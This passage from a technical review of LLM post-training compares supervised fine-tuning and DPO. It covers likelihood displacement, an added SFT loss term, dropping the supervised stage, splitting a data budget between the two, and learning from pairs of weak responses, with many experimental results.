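A longer SFT stage made the squeezing worse. In experiments with zero, one or ten epochs of SFT before DPO, and the same learning rate in both stages, the probabilities of the tracked responses fell faster after more SFT. At first, SFT on chosen responses also makes the rejected ones slightly more likely, because the two are similar. With more epochs, the model becomes confident in the exact chosen wording and the rejected responses become less likely. DPO then starts from a more peaked distribution and lowers the probability of responses that are already unlikely. SFT can therefore run too long even when it makes good responses common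 enough to learn from.

Their remedy is to run SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones. Rejected responses in these datasets are often reasonable answers, and making them more likely first keeps DPO from lowering the probability of text that was already improbable. They had two other models judge the resulting model against one that had the usual SFT.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 |
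|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra SFT made the model slightly worse before DPO but better after it. The judges disagree about the size of these effects. The extended stage also covers twice as many distinct responses, so reduced squeezing may not explain the whole gain. The pattern matches Wang and colleagues' finding that the best-scoring SFT checkpoint can be the wrong one for DPO.

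### How the two explanations fit together

The proof of the squeezing effect leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. When the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, that push cancels the squeezing effect on the other tokens' logits. Razin and colleagues proved that, in this case, the chosen token cannot become less likely in their single-prompt setting if the hidden vector stays fixed. Squeezing therefore can't explain the "No" and "Never" result, which depends on the hidden vector moving. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation and argue that squeezing dominates when the text before the two tokens differs, as it does once two long responses have diverged.

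In practice, Ren and Sutherland's analysis favours training on rejected responses that the model is likely to produce, while Razin and colleagues favour pairs whose two responses the model represents differently. The refusal experiment used on-policy pairs and still failed badly, so sampling responses from the model is not enough if the two responses are nearly the same.

Later work has replicated the squeezing effect and extended the analysis to other settings. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) replicates the effect using a model, Pythia-410M, and a dataset from the original experiments. As the chosen and rejected responses become less likely, probability moves to the model's most confident outputs. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that process images and text. It traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates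 from the chosen ones but that still produce large, noisy updates. *SPS* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where an overly peaked distribution reduces exploration.

Displacement also tends to continue once it starts. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked chosen responses through four epochs of DPO. Of those that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in all of the next three. With SquaredPO, an alternative loss that pulls a response's probability back towards the reference model's more strongly as it falls, the figure was 4.21%.

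### Adding an SFT term to the preference loss

A simpler remedy is to keep some SFT inside the preference stage. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use this loss for each pair:

L = L_DPO − α · log π(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺|

Here |y⁺| is the number of tokens in the chosen response, and α is the weight on the new term, which is the ordinary SFT loss averaged over those tokens. Papers often call this the negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, and some don't divide it by |y⁺|.

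In the opening example, the DPO loss was the same whether the chosen response's log-probability fell or rose by 5. If the response has 20 tokens and α is 1, the SFT term is 1.25 after the fall and 0.75 after the rise, so the full loss is lower when the log-probability rises.

Razin and colleagues derived the effect of the SFT term when training on a single pair. If the loss is not divided by length, the term adds α‖∇ log π(y⁺ | x)‖² to the rate at which the chosen response's log-probability changes. This amount is never negative, so the term never lowers the log-probability directly. The log-probability can still fall if the DPO part of the loss lowers it by more than the SFT term raises it.

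Meta used the term in the DPO stage of Llama 3 in 2024, with a weight of 0.2.

Pang and colleagues tested the term on GSM8K. Llama-2-70B-Chat wrote 30 solutions to each training problem, and they paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. These are the test scores after one round of training:

| Starting model | DPO | DPO with the SFT term |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 61.8% | 73.1% |
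| The same model after SFT on the chosen solutions | 60.3% | 73.1% |

The model scored 55.6% before any of this training and 65.2% after SFT alone on the chosen solutions. Plain DPO therefore scored lower than SFT, even though SFT used only the chosen half of the same data. Plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely, especially when SFT came first, while DPO with the added term made them more likely. The problem with SFT alone was that it raised the probability of the wrong solutions almost as much as that of the right ones.

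Running SFT before DPO did not substitute for including an SFT term in the DPO loss. When the loss included that term, the extra SFT stage made no difference. This doesn't show that SFT is unnecessary, because the starting model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, had already been instruction-tuned.

### The SFT term as a guard against over-optimisation

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives another justification for the term, a theoretical one that starts from over-optimisation rather than displacement. In the over-optimisation problem described earlier, a reward model scores a response far too highly because the preference data hardly cover it.

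Their solution is to be pessimistic. For each candidate model, assume the reward that makes it look worst while still fitting the preference data reasonably well, then choose the model that does best under that assumption. Formally, find the π that maximises the minimum, over rewards r, of

η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L_pref(r)

L_pref is the reward model's loss on the preference pairs, and η controls how pessimistic the objective is. E_base[r] is the average reward of a baseline set of responses that the data cover well. Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses as this baseline. The formula subtracts E_base[r] because comparisons show only differences in reward.

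Under some conditions on the possible rewards, the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped. For a fixed reward, the best model is then the π* derived earlier for RLHF, and the highest value of E_π[r] − β · KL is β log Z(x). What remains is to choose the reward that minimises the average of

η · ( β log Z(x) − r(x, y⁺) ) + L_pref(r)

The bracket is large when some response has a much higher reward than the chosen one, so minimising it discourages inflated rewards. The last step replaces r with β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x), as in the derivation of DPO. Z(x) cancels, L_pref becomes the DPO loss, and apart from a constant the rest is −ηβ log π(y⁺ | x), which is the SFT term with weight ηβ.

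Suppose there are three possible responses, a, b and c, and one comparison, in which a beats b. The DPO loss doesn't constrain c, so once b has zero probability, giving a and c 50% each is as good as giving a 100%. Adding the SFT term makes 100% on a the only optimum. Changing β does not achieve this, because β affects how strongly each pair pushes the model but not in which direction.

Liu and colleagues prove that their method's shortfall against any model that the data cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preference pairs. The guarantee is loose because it includes a factor of (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of possible rewards. This factor is above 22,000 when R = 5. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum. It gives a reason to include the term but doesn't show how much the term will help.

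In experiments on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, the term kept the probability of the chosen responses clearly higher than plain DPO did. Quality improved only slightly. GPT-4 preferred the new model to the DPO model in 56% of 150 comparisons for one and 54% for the other, too few comparisons to clearly distinguish either result from a tie. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the second.

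### When the term helps

Chat models seem to benefit from a much weaker SFT term than Pang and colleagues used for mathematics. Pang and colleagues tried weights from 0.25 to 2 and chose 1. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five weights between 0.01 and 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval 2 result at 0.03. At the start of training, the SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss with a weight of 0.5, so it was roughly 6% as large with a weight of 0.03. The lower weight for chat fits the idea that displacement does less harm when many responses are acceptable, although the models and data also differ.

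The right weight can also change during a run. As the margin grows, DPO gives a pair less weight, while α stays fixed. In the opening example, the weight on the DPO gradient falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The SFT term has 20 tokens and α = 1, so its weight stays at 0.05. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that this leaves no good fixed value of α, since a small α doesn't fully correct DPO, and a large one lets the SFT term dominate the updates and increases the risk of overfitting.

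The term can make results worse even in mathematics. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) added it to DPO on multi-turn solutions, and performance dropped. In the third round of training, the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses were −126 and −222 with the term, against −166 and −350 without it. The term raised the average for chosen responses by 40, as intended, but it raised the average for rejected ones by 128, so the margin was only about half as large. Preventing displacement doesn't help if the model also becomes worse at avoiding bad solutions.

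*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the fall in the probability of chosen responses largely disappeared in training with an SFT term, but it did not test the same loss without the term, so this is weak evidence that the term was needed. It also cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original DPO after a correction for multiple tests.

*Agentic-DPO* (2026) trained models to call software tools, and tested removing the SFT term and the earlier SFT stage separately. Without the SFT term, accuracy on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, was 72.5% for Qwen3.5-2B and 62.5% for Gemma3-4B, 14 to 18 points below the full method. Without the earlier SFT stage, accuracy was 0% for both models because the test's parser rejected every output for breaking the required format.

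## Experiments that remove or shrink the supervised stage

Skipping SFT cut accuracy to 0% in the tool-use experiment because the model's outputs did not follow the required format. In other experiments the damage ranges from severe to none. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether something else, such as the prompt or the reward, supplies the format instead.

### DPO straight from the base model

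Zephyr is a chat model that Hugging Face built from the base model Mistral-7B, using UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for DPO. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) compared four versions of the model to see what each stage contributed, with one epoch of training per stage. GPT-4 judged the versions on two tests. On MT-Bench, it rates answers to questions and follow-up questions from 1 to 10. On the original AlpacaEval, it compares answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older and much weaker baseline than the one in AlpacaEval 2.

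| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Tunstall and colleagues concluded that models can't learn from feedback at all without SFT. Their scores show that DPO alone was far from sufficient, but they don't support this stronger claim, because the comparison has no score for the base model, Mistral-7B, before post-training. If it would have scored 3 on MT-Bench, it learned something from DPO alone, but if it would have scored 5, DPO made it slightly worse.

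In the Zephyr experiments, one epoch of DPO added little to SFT. It raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.4 points, less than the uncertainty of about 1.2 points in each score, and the MT-Bench score by 0.36. The released version of Zephyr had three epochs of DPO and did better, scoring 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6% on AlpacaEval. More SFT on the chosen responses lowered both scores, so DPO's contribution did not come only from exposure to better answers.

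The outputs suggest that the DPO-only model was more capable than its scores imply. On an MT-Bench question about what position a runner is in after overtaking the second person in a race, the DPO-only model and the full model gave the same correct answer, word for word. The DPO-only model then kept going, repeatedly printing the markers that open the system, user and assistant turns.

The DPO loss offers a likely explanation. Every SFT example ends with an end-of-answer marker, so SFT consistently raises that marker's probability. In a preference pair, both responses normally end with the same marker. DPO raises its probability after the chosen response and lowers it after the rejected one, so the two effects largely cancel. The same should apply to any other feature that both responses share. DPO mainly teaches a model how chosen responses differ from rejected ones, but a base model also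 has to learn what all acceptable answers have in common.

The DPO-only model may also have differed little from the base model. Tunstall and colleagues set DPO's peak learning rate to one-fortieth of the SFT rate. That rate suits small corrections to a model that can already chat, but it may be too low to teach a base model to chat. A fairer test of DPO alone would tune the learning rate and duration for training directly from the base model.

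### When skipping SFT raises the score

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reported a very different result from nearly the same setup. It compared DPO with three of its variants on the UltraFeedback data, starting each method once from Zephyr's SFT checkpoint and once from Mistral-7B itself.

IPO trains toward a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses instead of an ever larger one. KTO uses a label marking each response as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. CPO drops the reference model and adds an SFT term on the chosen response.

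Without a separate SFT stage, DPO and IPO scored below the SFT model on MT-Bench, much as in the Zephyr experiment, while KTO and CPO roughly matched it. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO and CPO don't require SFT. This is misleading for CPO, because its loss includes SFT on the chosen responses. KTO's loss has no such term, so KTO is the only one of the four methods that roughly matched the SFT model without any SFT.

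Scores on the other benchmarks were higher without SFT. Each cell in the table gives the score with SFT, then the score without it. TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Method | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.6% / 36.0% | 44.8% / 51.2% | 59.9% / 63.1% |
| IPO | 31.3% / 19.9% | 41.4% / 52.3% | 59.9% / 62.4% |
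| KTO | 34.7% / 42.2% | 45.9% / 53.0% | 59.5% / 62.3% |
| CPO | 27.9% / 34.2% | 45.1% / 50.0% | 59.1% / 62.6% |

SFT alone scored 26.8%, 43.7% and 60.9% on the three tests. Apart from IPO on GSM8K, every method did better without the SFT stage.

The tests probably explain part of this. Saeidi and colleagues put five worked solutions in every GSM8K prompt and five answered questions in every MMLU prompt, so a base model could copy their format. The TruthfulQA score comes from the probabilities the model gives to ready-made answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. A model that never learned to end its turn loses little on tests like these but a lot on MT-Bench.

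SFT on UltraChat, a set of conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, may also have made Mistral-7B less accurate. In that case, the models without SFT scored higher because they kept more of the base model's abilities, not because they learned more from preference training. The base model's scores would show whether this happened, but this comparison omits them too.

A third set of runs started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, so "without SFT" here means without a further round of it. The preference methods scored between 7.08 and 7.60 on MT-Bench and between 64% and 68% on TruthfulQA. The same starting model after SFT on UltraChat scored 7.47 and 49%. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the higher truthfulness to the instruction-tuned starting point, but the scores would fit equally well if SFT on UltraChat had made the comparison model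 less truthful.

The preference stage needed little data when it followed SFT. All four methods scored highest on MT-Bench when trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 of the roughly 63,000 preference pairs. Saeidi and colleagues suggest that SFT had already produced most of the improvement.

### Preference pairs that repeat the supervised task

SFT can also be unnecessary because the preference data contain the same information as the SFT data. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen response and the wrong label the rejected one.

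| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Feng and Yang ran each version once and chose the best checkpoint using the same questions they used to score it, so they don't treat the differences as significant. They attribute DPO's success without SFT to the similarity between the two training signals.

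The similarity is closer than that explanation suggests. Let p be the probability of the correct label and let z = log( p / (1 − p) ). With only two labels, the SFT loss is

−log p = −log σ(z)

The DPO loss printed in the paper has no reference model. For two labels, it becomes

−log σ(βz)

At β = 1 this is the SFT loss. At Feng and Yang's setting of 0.2, each example's gradient has the same direction as under SFT and differs only in size. The paper does not specify whether the code uses a reference model, as standard DPO does. If it does, z in the second formula becomes z − z_ref, where z_ref is the frozen model's value of z for the same example. This also changes only the gradient's size.

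So DPO was almost bound to match SFT here, with or without a reference model. The result depends on having only two possible answers, since lowering the probability of one then raises the probability of the other. In ordinary text, lowering the probability of a rejected response can raise the probability of any other response, not just the preferred one.

Feng and Yang also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, a task with many possible answers, but here they used DPO only after SFT. DPO added at most 0.28 points to a score of about 42 for character overlap with the original, roughly the variation between random seeds. Making more preference pairs from the same 65 prompts produced no gain.

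### Dividing a fixed budget

Developers usually have to decide how to split a limited budget between example answers and preference judgments, rather than choose between a full SFT stage and none. Raghavendra and colleagues studied this split in more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. They varied the total from 100 to 20,000 examples and allocated 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the examples to SFT.

Raghavendra and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and checked their results on smaller models from both families. They trained and tested four skills separately: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving GSM8K problems. Most runs used DPO for the preference stage, and some used KTO. The two stages used different prompts because reusing prompts had lowered performance in early experiments.

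With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best, probably because the model can learn from every token of an example answer, while a preference label only shows which of two answers is better. With more examples, the best results came from using a larger share for preference training. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT worked about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

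The size of the benefit depended on the task. In mathematics, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

These results are based on the assumption that an example answer and a preference judgment cost the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o produce the mathematics data, each SFT example cost $0.0023 and each preference judgment $0.0011. At those prices, 10,000 SFT examples cost $23 and 10,000 judgments cost $11. Fine-tuning on either set takes about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written answer and $0.67 for a judgment.

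They then recalculated the results for a range of prices, with an SFT example costing from a fifth as much as a preference judgment to ten times as much. Spending mainly on SFT worked best only when the budget was small or SFT examples were much cheaper than judgments. Otherwise, the best plan was some SFT followed by preference data.

### The cold-start problem

With larger budgets, less SFT generally gave better results, but removing it entirely made them worse. When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on base models, they encountered the cold-start problem. The smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. Given enough data, the 8-billion-parameter model got better at summarisation and following instructions, but it made only modest progress in mathematics.

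To find out how much SFT was needed, one paper trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples in total, with SFT making up 10%, 1% or none of them. Even a small share made a large difference in mathematics. The paper reports a 15–20% gain on GSM8K from using less than 10% of the budget for SFT, but doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. Instruction following improved more gradually.

They also read 50 GSM8K responses from each model by hand, checking each for a correct answer, any step-by-step reasoning, and the exact layout the prompt had asked for. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase despite the instruction to show its steps. DPO alone produced some step-by-step reasoning but rarely the right layout, and it didn't meaningfully improve accuracy. When the model was trained on 1,000 SFT examples before DPO, it followed the layout and solved many more problems.

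In one of the problems, Gloria can buy either a pair of boots or two pairs of heels that together cost $5 less. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The table gives each model's response to this problem and its average response length over the 50 problems. The training solutions averaged 457 characters.

| Training | Average length in characters | Response to the boots problem |
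|---|---|---|
| None | 289 | $200, with no working |
| 1,000 SFT examples | 426 | Correct layout, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 |
| 10,000 preference pairs | 568 | Numbered lines that end up repeating one sentence, with no answer |
| 1,000 SFT examples, then 9,000 preference pairs | 446 | Correct layout and the correct answer, $104 |

In this example, SFT supplied the layout and preference training fixed the reasoning. A single problem can illustrate how the stages could divide the work, but it can't establish that they usually do so. DPO alone produced longer responses than any other training did, but much of the extra text was rambling. The response lengths are therefore more consistent with the hand analysis than with a lack of effort.

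Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that DPO penalises step-by-step answers when the reference model hardly ever gives them. To test this, they ran DPO on the base model with a lower β, which weakens the penalty for moving away from that model. Mathematics scores rose only slightly. The small gain fits the formula for the best model under the penalty, in which a β of 0.1 is already low enough for preference training to overcome a very poor start. If the penalty isn't the main obstacle, the data are more likely to be.

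The method Raghavendra and colleagues used to make the mathematics pairs supports this. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B that had already gone through SFT on 1,000 solutions wrote the responses, and GPT-4o scored them for correctness and layout. Since an SFT model wrote both responses in each pair, most of them probably followed the layout. The layout would then have cancelled out, as Zephyr's end-of-turn marker did, and DPO would have done little to make it more likely.

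The origin of the pairs also gave the run with 10% SFT an advantage. Its model had gone through nearly the same training as the model that wrote the responses, so the pairs were close to on-policy for it but off-policy for the base model. The SFT problems also came from GSM8K's training set, while the preference problems came from another dataset, so only SFT gave practice on problems from the same source as the test. The gain from a little SFT is real, but format is probably not its only cause. The run with no SFT also depended on SFT indirectly, because a fine-tuned model wrote its preference data, and its budget doesn't count the 1,000 solutions needed to produce that data.

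KTO benefited from a small SFT stage in the same way as DPO. This seems to contradict Saeidi and colleagues, whose KTO model got its best GSM8K score without SFT. Their prompts included five worked solutions, which may have done some of what SFT otherwise has to do, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues described the layout in words, without examples. The models and training data also differ, so the prompts may not be the only reason for the different results.

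All the models in the budget study had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and skipping SFT hurt the larger ones less, so the cold-start problem may shrink further with size. The preference data were fixed in advance, so the results don't include the gains that come from fresh samples. GPT-4o judged the summaries and helpful answers, so its biases may have influenced those two results.

Raghavendra and colleagues' budget study saved computing time by using LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Whether training uses LoRA can matter more than the order of the stages. In Feng and Yang's experiments, three epochs of SFT reached 89.2% accuracy when they trained all the weights but at most 86.3% with LoRA. DPO after SFT added 0.8 points with LoRA and 0.2 without it. If larger models behave similarly, the budget study may overstate what preference training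 adds to SFT.

### How long SFT should run

Tunstall and colleagues got Zephyr's best MT-Bench score from one epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO. After more than one epoch of SFT, longer DPO training made the model worse, as we would expect from the squeezing effect.

The opposite happened on a harder task. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in C and C++ code. Each test item pairs flawed code with its repaired version. The model gets credit only if it identifies the cause of the flaw in the first and recognises that the flaw is gone from the second. Qwen3-4B passed 7.5% of the items before any of this training.

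For SFT, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote several analyses of each piece of code, and another model filtered out the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues then ran two preference methods, DPO and ORPO, from checkpoints saved after different numbers of SFT epochs. ORPO combines an SFT loss and a preference loss in a single stage.

Running SFT for five epochs instead of one before preference training raised DPO's score by 34.9% and ORPO's by 14.5%, both in relative terms. ORPO scored higher after one epoch of SFT, but DPO overtook it with more epochs. The best scores were 16.9% for DPO and 15.1% for ORPO. If those came from the five-epoch checkpoint, the scores after one epoch were about 12.6% for DPO and 13.2% for ORPO.

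Li and colleagues conclude that DPO depends more on a good SFT model than ORPO does. This makes sense, since ORPO continues to train on example answers throughout. But the two methods also used different data, with responses written by the SFT model for DPO and by a stronger model for ORPO. If Li and colleagues sampled new pairs from each checkpoint, longer SFT gave DPO better training data as well as a better starting point. A stronger checkpoint also produces more usable pairs, because it solves more of the hard items at least once in eight attempts.

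The SFT model's score also rose with each epoch, to 15.0%, so part of the 34.9% comes directly from SFT and would have appeared even if DPO had added the same amount every time. At the end, DPO was only 2 points ahead of SFT alone.

The difference between Zephyr and this study probably reflects how much each model still had to learn. A model can learn the general way of answering that UltraChat teaches in one epoch, but the model in this study was still getting better at finding flaws in code after five. Li and colleagues also used a slightly different DPO loss, which averaged the log-probabilities over each response's tokens instead of adding them up.

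The quality of the SFT examples had an even larger effect than the number of epochs. In one version, the stronger model saw a description of the flaw and the repair before writing its analysis. This is a common way to get correct analyses of difficult code, but the model trained on them learned to report flaws that weren't there. Training on filtered analyses written without this information gave a score three times as high. That puts the first version at about 5%, below Qwen3-4B's score before training, so a supervised stage can leave a model worse off than having none.

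Li and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. By default, the reward depended on whether a judge model found that the analysis matched the flaw's known cause. With a more detailed reward that graded the type, location and explanation of the flaw separately, GRPO reached 21.1%, more than any other training method in the study. GRPO did much worse without SFT than when it started from any SFT checkpoint.

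Too much SFT also hurt GRPO, whose score was 9.1% lower in relative terms when it started from five epochs of SFT instead of three. The share of items the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell sharply, which suggests that its responses had become too similar. The best SFT checkpoint for DPO was therefore not the best for GRPO, and a developer who chose by SFT score alone would have picked the wrong checkpoint for reinforcement learning. These experiments cover one small model and one kind of task, so the exact number of epochs is unlikely to apply to other models or tasks.

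### Reinforcement learning without SFT

In early 2025, DeepSeek showed that GRPO can work without SFT by training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the model's reward as having two parts. One checked accuracy, for example by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code, and the other checked that the model put its reasoning between a pair of tags.

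The model's performance rose throughout training, and its responses grew longer. It also began to reconsider its earlier steps, often with phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively", according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). It learned this without example solutions. A large enough base model can therefore learn to reason well without SFT when its answers are easy to check.

R1-Zero differs from DPO on a base model partly because its reward directly included format. A response with the right tags could score higher than one without them even if both answers were wrong, so the model could still learn from a group of failed attempts. A preference pair, by contrast, teaches the model little about a format that both responses already follow. R1-Zero also started with a template that told it to write out its reasoning before the answer (*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*,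 2025).

A checkable reward also gives no accuracy credit to the clearer of two wrong solutions, whereas a labeler might prefer it. On-policy sampling helped too, by exposing the model's own failures. If R1-Zero had repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, as the DPO-only model did on the boots problem, it would have earned no accuracy reward for that response.

Fresh samples also let early gains lead to further gains, but the base model must still succeed occasionally at the start. DeepSeek-V3-Base may have managed without SFT, when Qwen3-4B could not, because it is far larger. The difference in tasks may also matter, since finding security flaws is very different from solving mathematics problems.

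R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, problems that its reward didn't cover. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) links the language mixing to a base model trained mostly on English and Chinese. To fix both problems, DeepSeek brought SFT back for the next model, R1. It first trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language.

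DeepSeek then sampled solutions from the resulting model, kept the best ones and combined them with other material, such as writing tasks. DeepSeek used about 800,000 of these examples in a second SFT stage to restore general abilities. Training aimed at human preferences came only after both SFT stages, in a final round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

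## Experiments that compare supervised and preference training on the same data

Every preference pair contains a good answer, so a developer could ignore the rejected responses and run more SFT on the chosen ones. Comparing this with DPO tests whether preference training does more than supply good examples. Two earlier results suggest that the extra SFT can be less effective than DPO. It lowered Zephyr's scores, and on GSM8K, Pang and colleagues gained less from it than from DPO with an SFT term.

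### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An experiment can isolate the effect of the rejected responses only if the supervised and DPO runs start from the same model and use the same prompts and chosen responses. Otherwise, DPO may do better only because it was trained on better examples.

Compute is harder to match, because DPO processes two responses per prompt and SFT only one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, report that 100,000 pairs take four to six hours of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, while 100,000 examples take two to four hours of SFT. They gave DPO one pass through the data and tried one and two passes for SFT, so the two methods used roughly equal compute. The number of updates still differed, since their SFT batches were eight times as large. Each method also needs its own learning rate, so they tried several for each.

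### Learning from pairs of weak responses

The delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning the difference between two responses even when neither is better than what the model already writes. To test it, Geng and colleagues removed every response in UltraFeedback that came from a model ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. They then trained two Llama models on the rest. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

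| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The larger model lost the most points from SFT on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. SFT lowered its score from 78.2 to 59.9, while DPO raised it to 81.1. On AlpacaEval 2, SFT lowered the score from 24.9 to 8.9, and DPO raised it to 26.3.

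A simpler experiment used the number of bold headings as the measure of quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 per response when asked to include some.

| Training | Bold headings per response |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to another three | 6.1 |

With DPO, the model learned to add more headings rather than to use three, and it ended up turning almost every word into a heading. The preference pairs rewarded adding headings without setting a limit. Training without a limit is useful for accuracy but risky for anything a model can overdo.

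In another test, preference training taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to favor its own responses over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, so no chosen response was better than what it could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the same responses lowered the score to 62.7, and training with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the drop after reversal shows that the direction of the preference mattered.

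Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe built on Llama 3. Its preference data came from strong models, with GPT-4o choosing between their responses at a cost of about $10,000. They kept the prompts and the SFT model but used a small model's responses as chosen and an even smaller model's as rejected, with no judge. These are averages over eleven benchmarks:

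| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | several strong models | 63.0 |

The 3B Qwen model is "weak" only on average. It scores 63.1 on MATH, twice Tülu-3-8B-SFT's 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 after DPO may come partly from good examples. The 1.5B model is a better test on GSM8K because it scores lower than Tülu-3-8B-SFT there, 66.2 against 76.0. Training on its responses still raised Tülu's score to 79.8.

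Preference pairs can also move a model in the wrong direction. DPO on the pairs that prefer the 3B model's responses to the 1.5B model's cut average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safety training, from 90.1% to 74.7%. The 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one, so preferring its responses may have reduced resistance. The original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered resistance, to 79.1%, so the prompts in the preference data may be part of the cause.

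Geng and colleagues tested how much the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses matters. They made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse, and both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training. This looks like likelihood displacement, with Tülu moving away from two responses that were both better than its own.

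They also ran SFT on each Qwen model's responses. SFT helped only when those responses came from a model stronger than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and even SFT on the 72B model's responses helped less than DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model. The comparison favours DPO in two ways. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been trained on excellent examples, and the DPO result for each source of chosen responses is the best from up to six datasets, while each SFT result comes from a single dataset.

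### Why the difference between two weak models can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. Two "teachers" label the data, and a "student" learns to prefer the more accurate teacher's labels. With a simplified preference loss, examples on which the teachers agree have no effect, and the average update is

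(direction of the stronger teacher) − (direction of the weaker teacher)

The difference between the two teachers always points partly towards the truth, because the stronger teacher is closer to the truth. The rest of the difference is error, but with many dimensions this error is nearly unrelated to the student's errors, so a short run of training improves the student. With 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve a student that starts at 80%.

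The proof does not explain why SFT does harm, because a short run of SFT on the stronger teacher's labels would also help this student. The next table shows the highest accuracy the student reaches during training, assuming exact gradients and teacher errors unrelated to the student's.

| Training signal | Teachers' errors unrelated to each other | Teachers' errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
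| SFT on the stronger teacher's labels | 81.8% | 81.8% |
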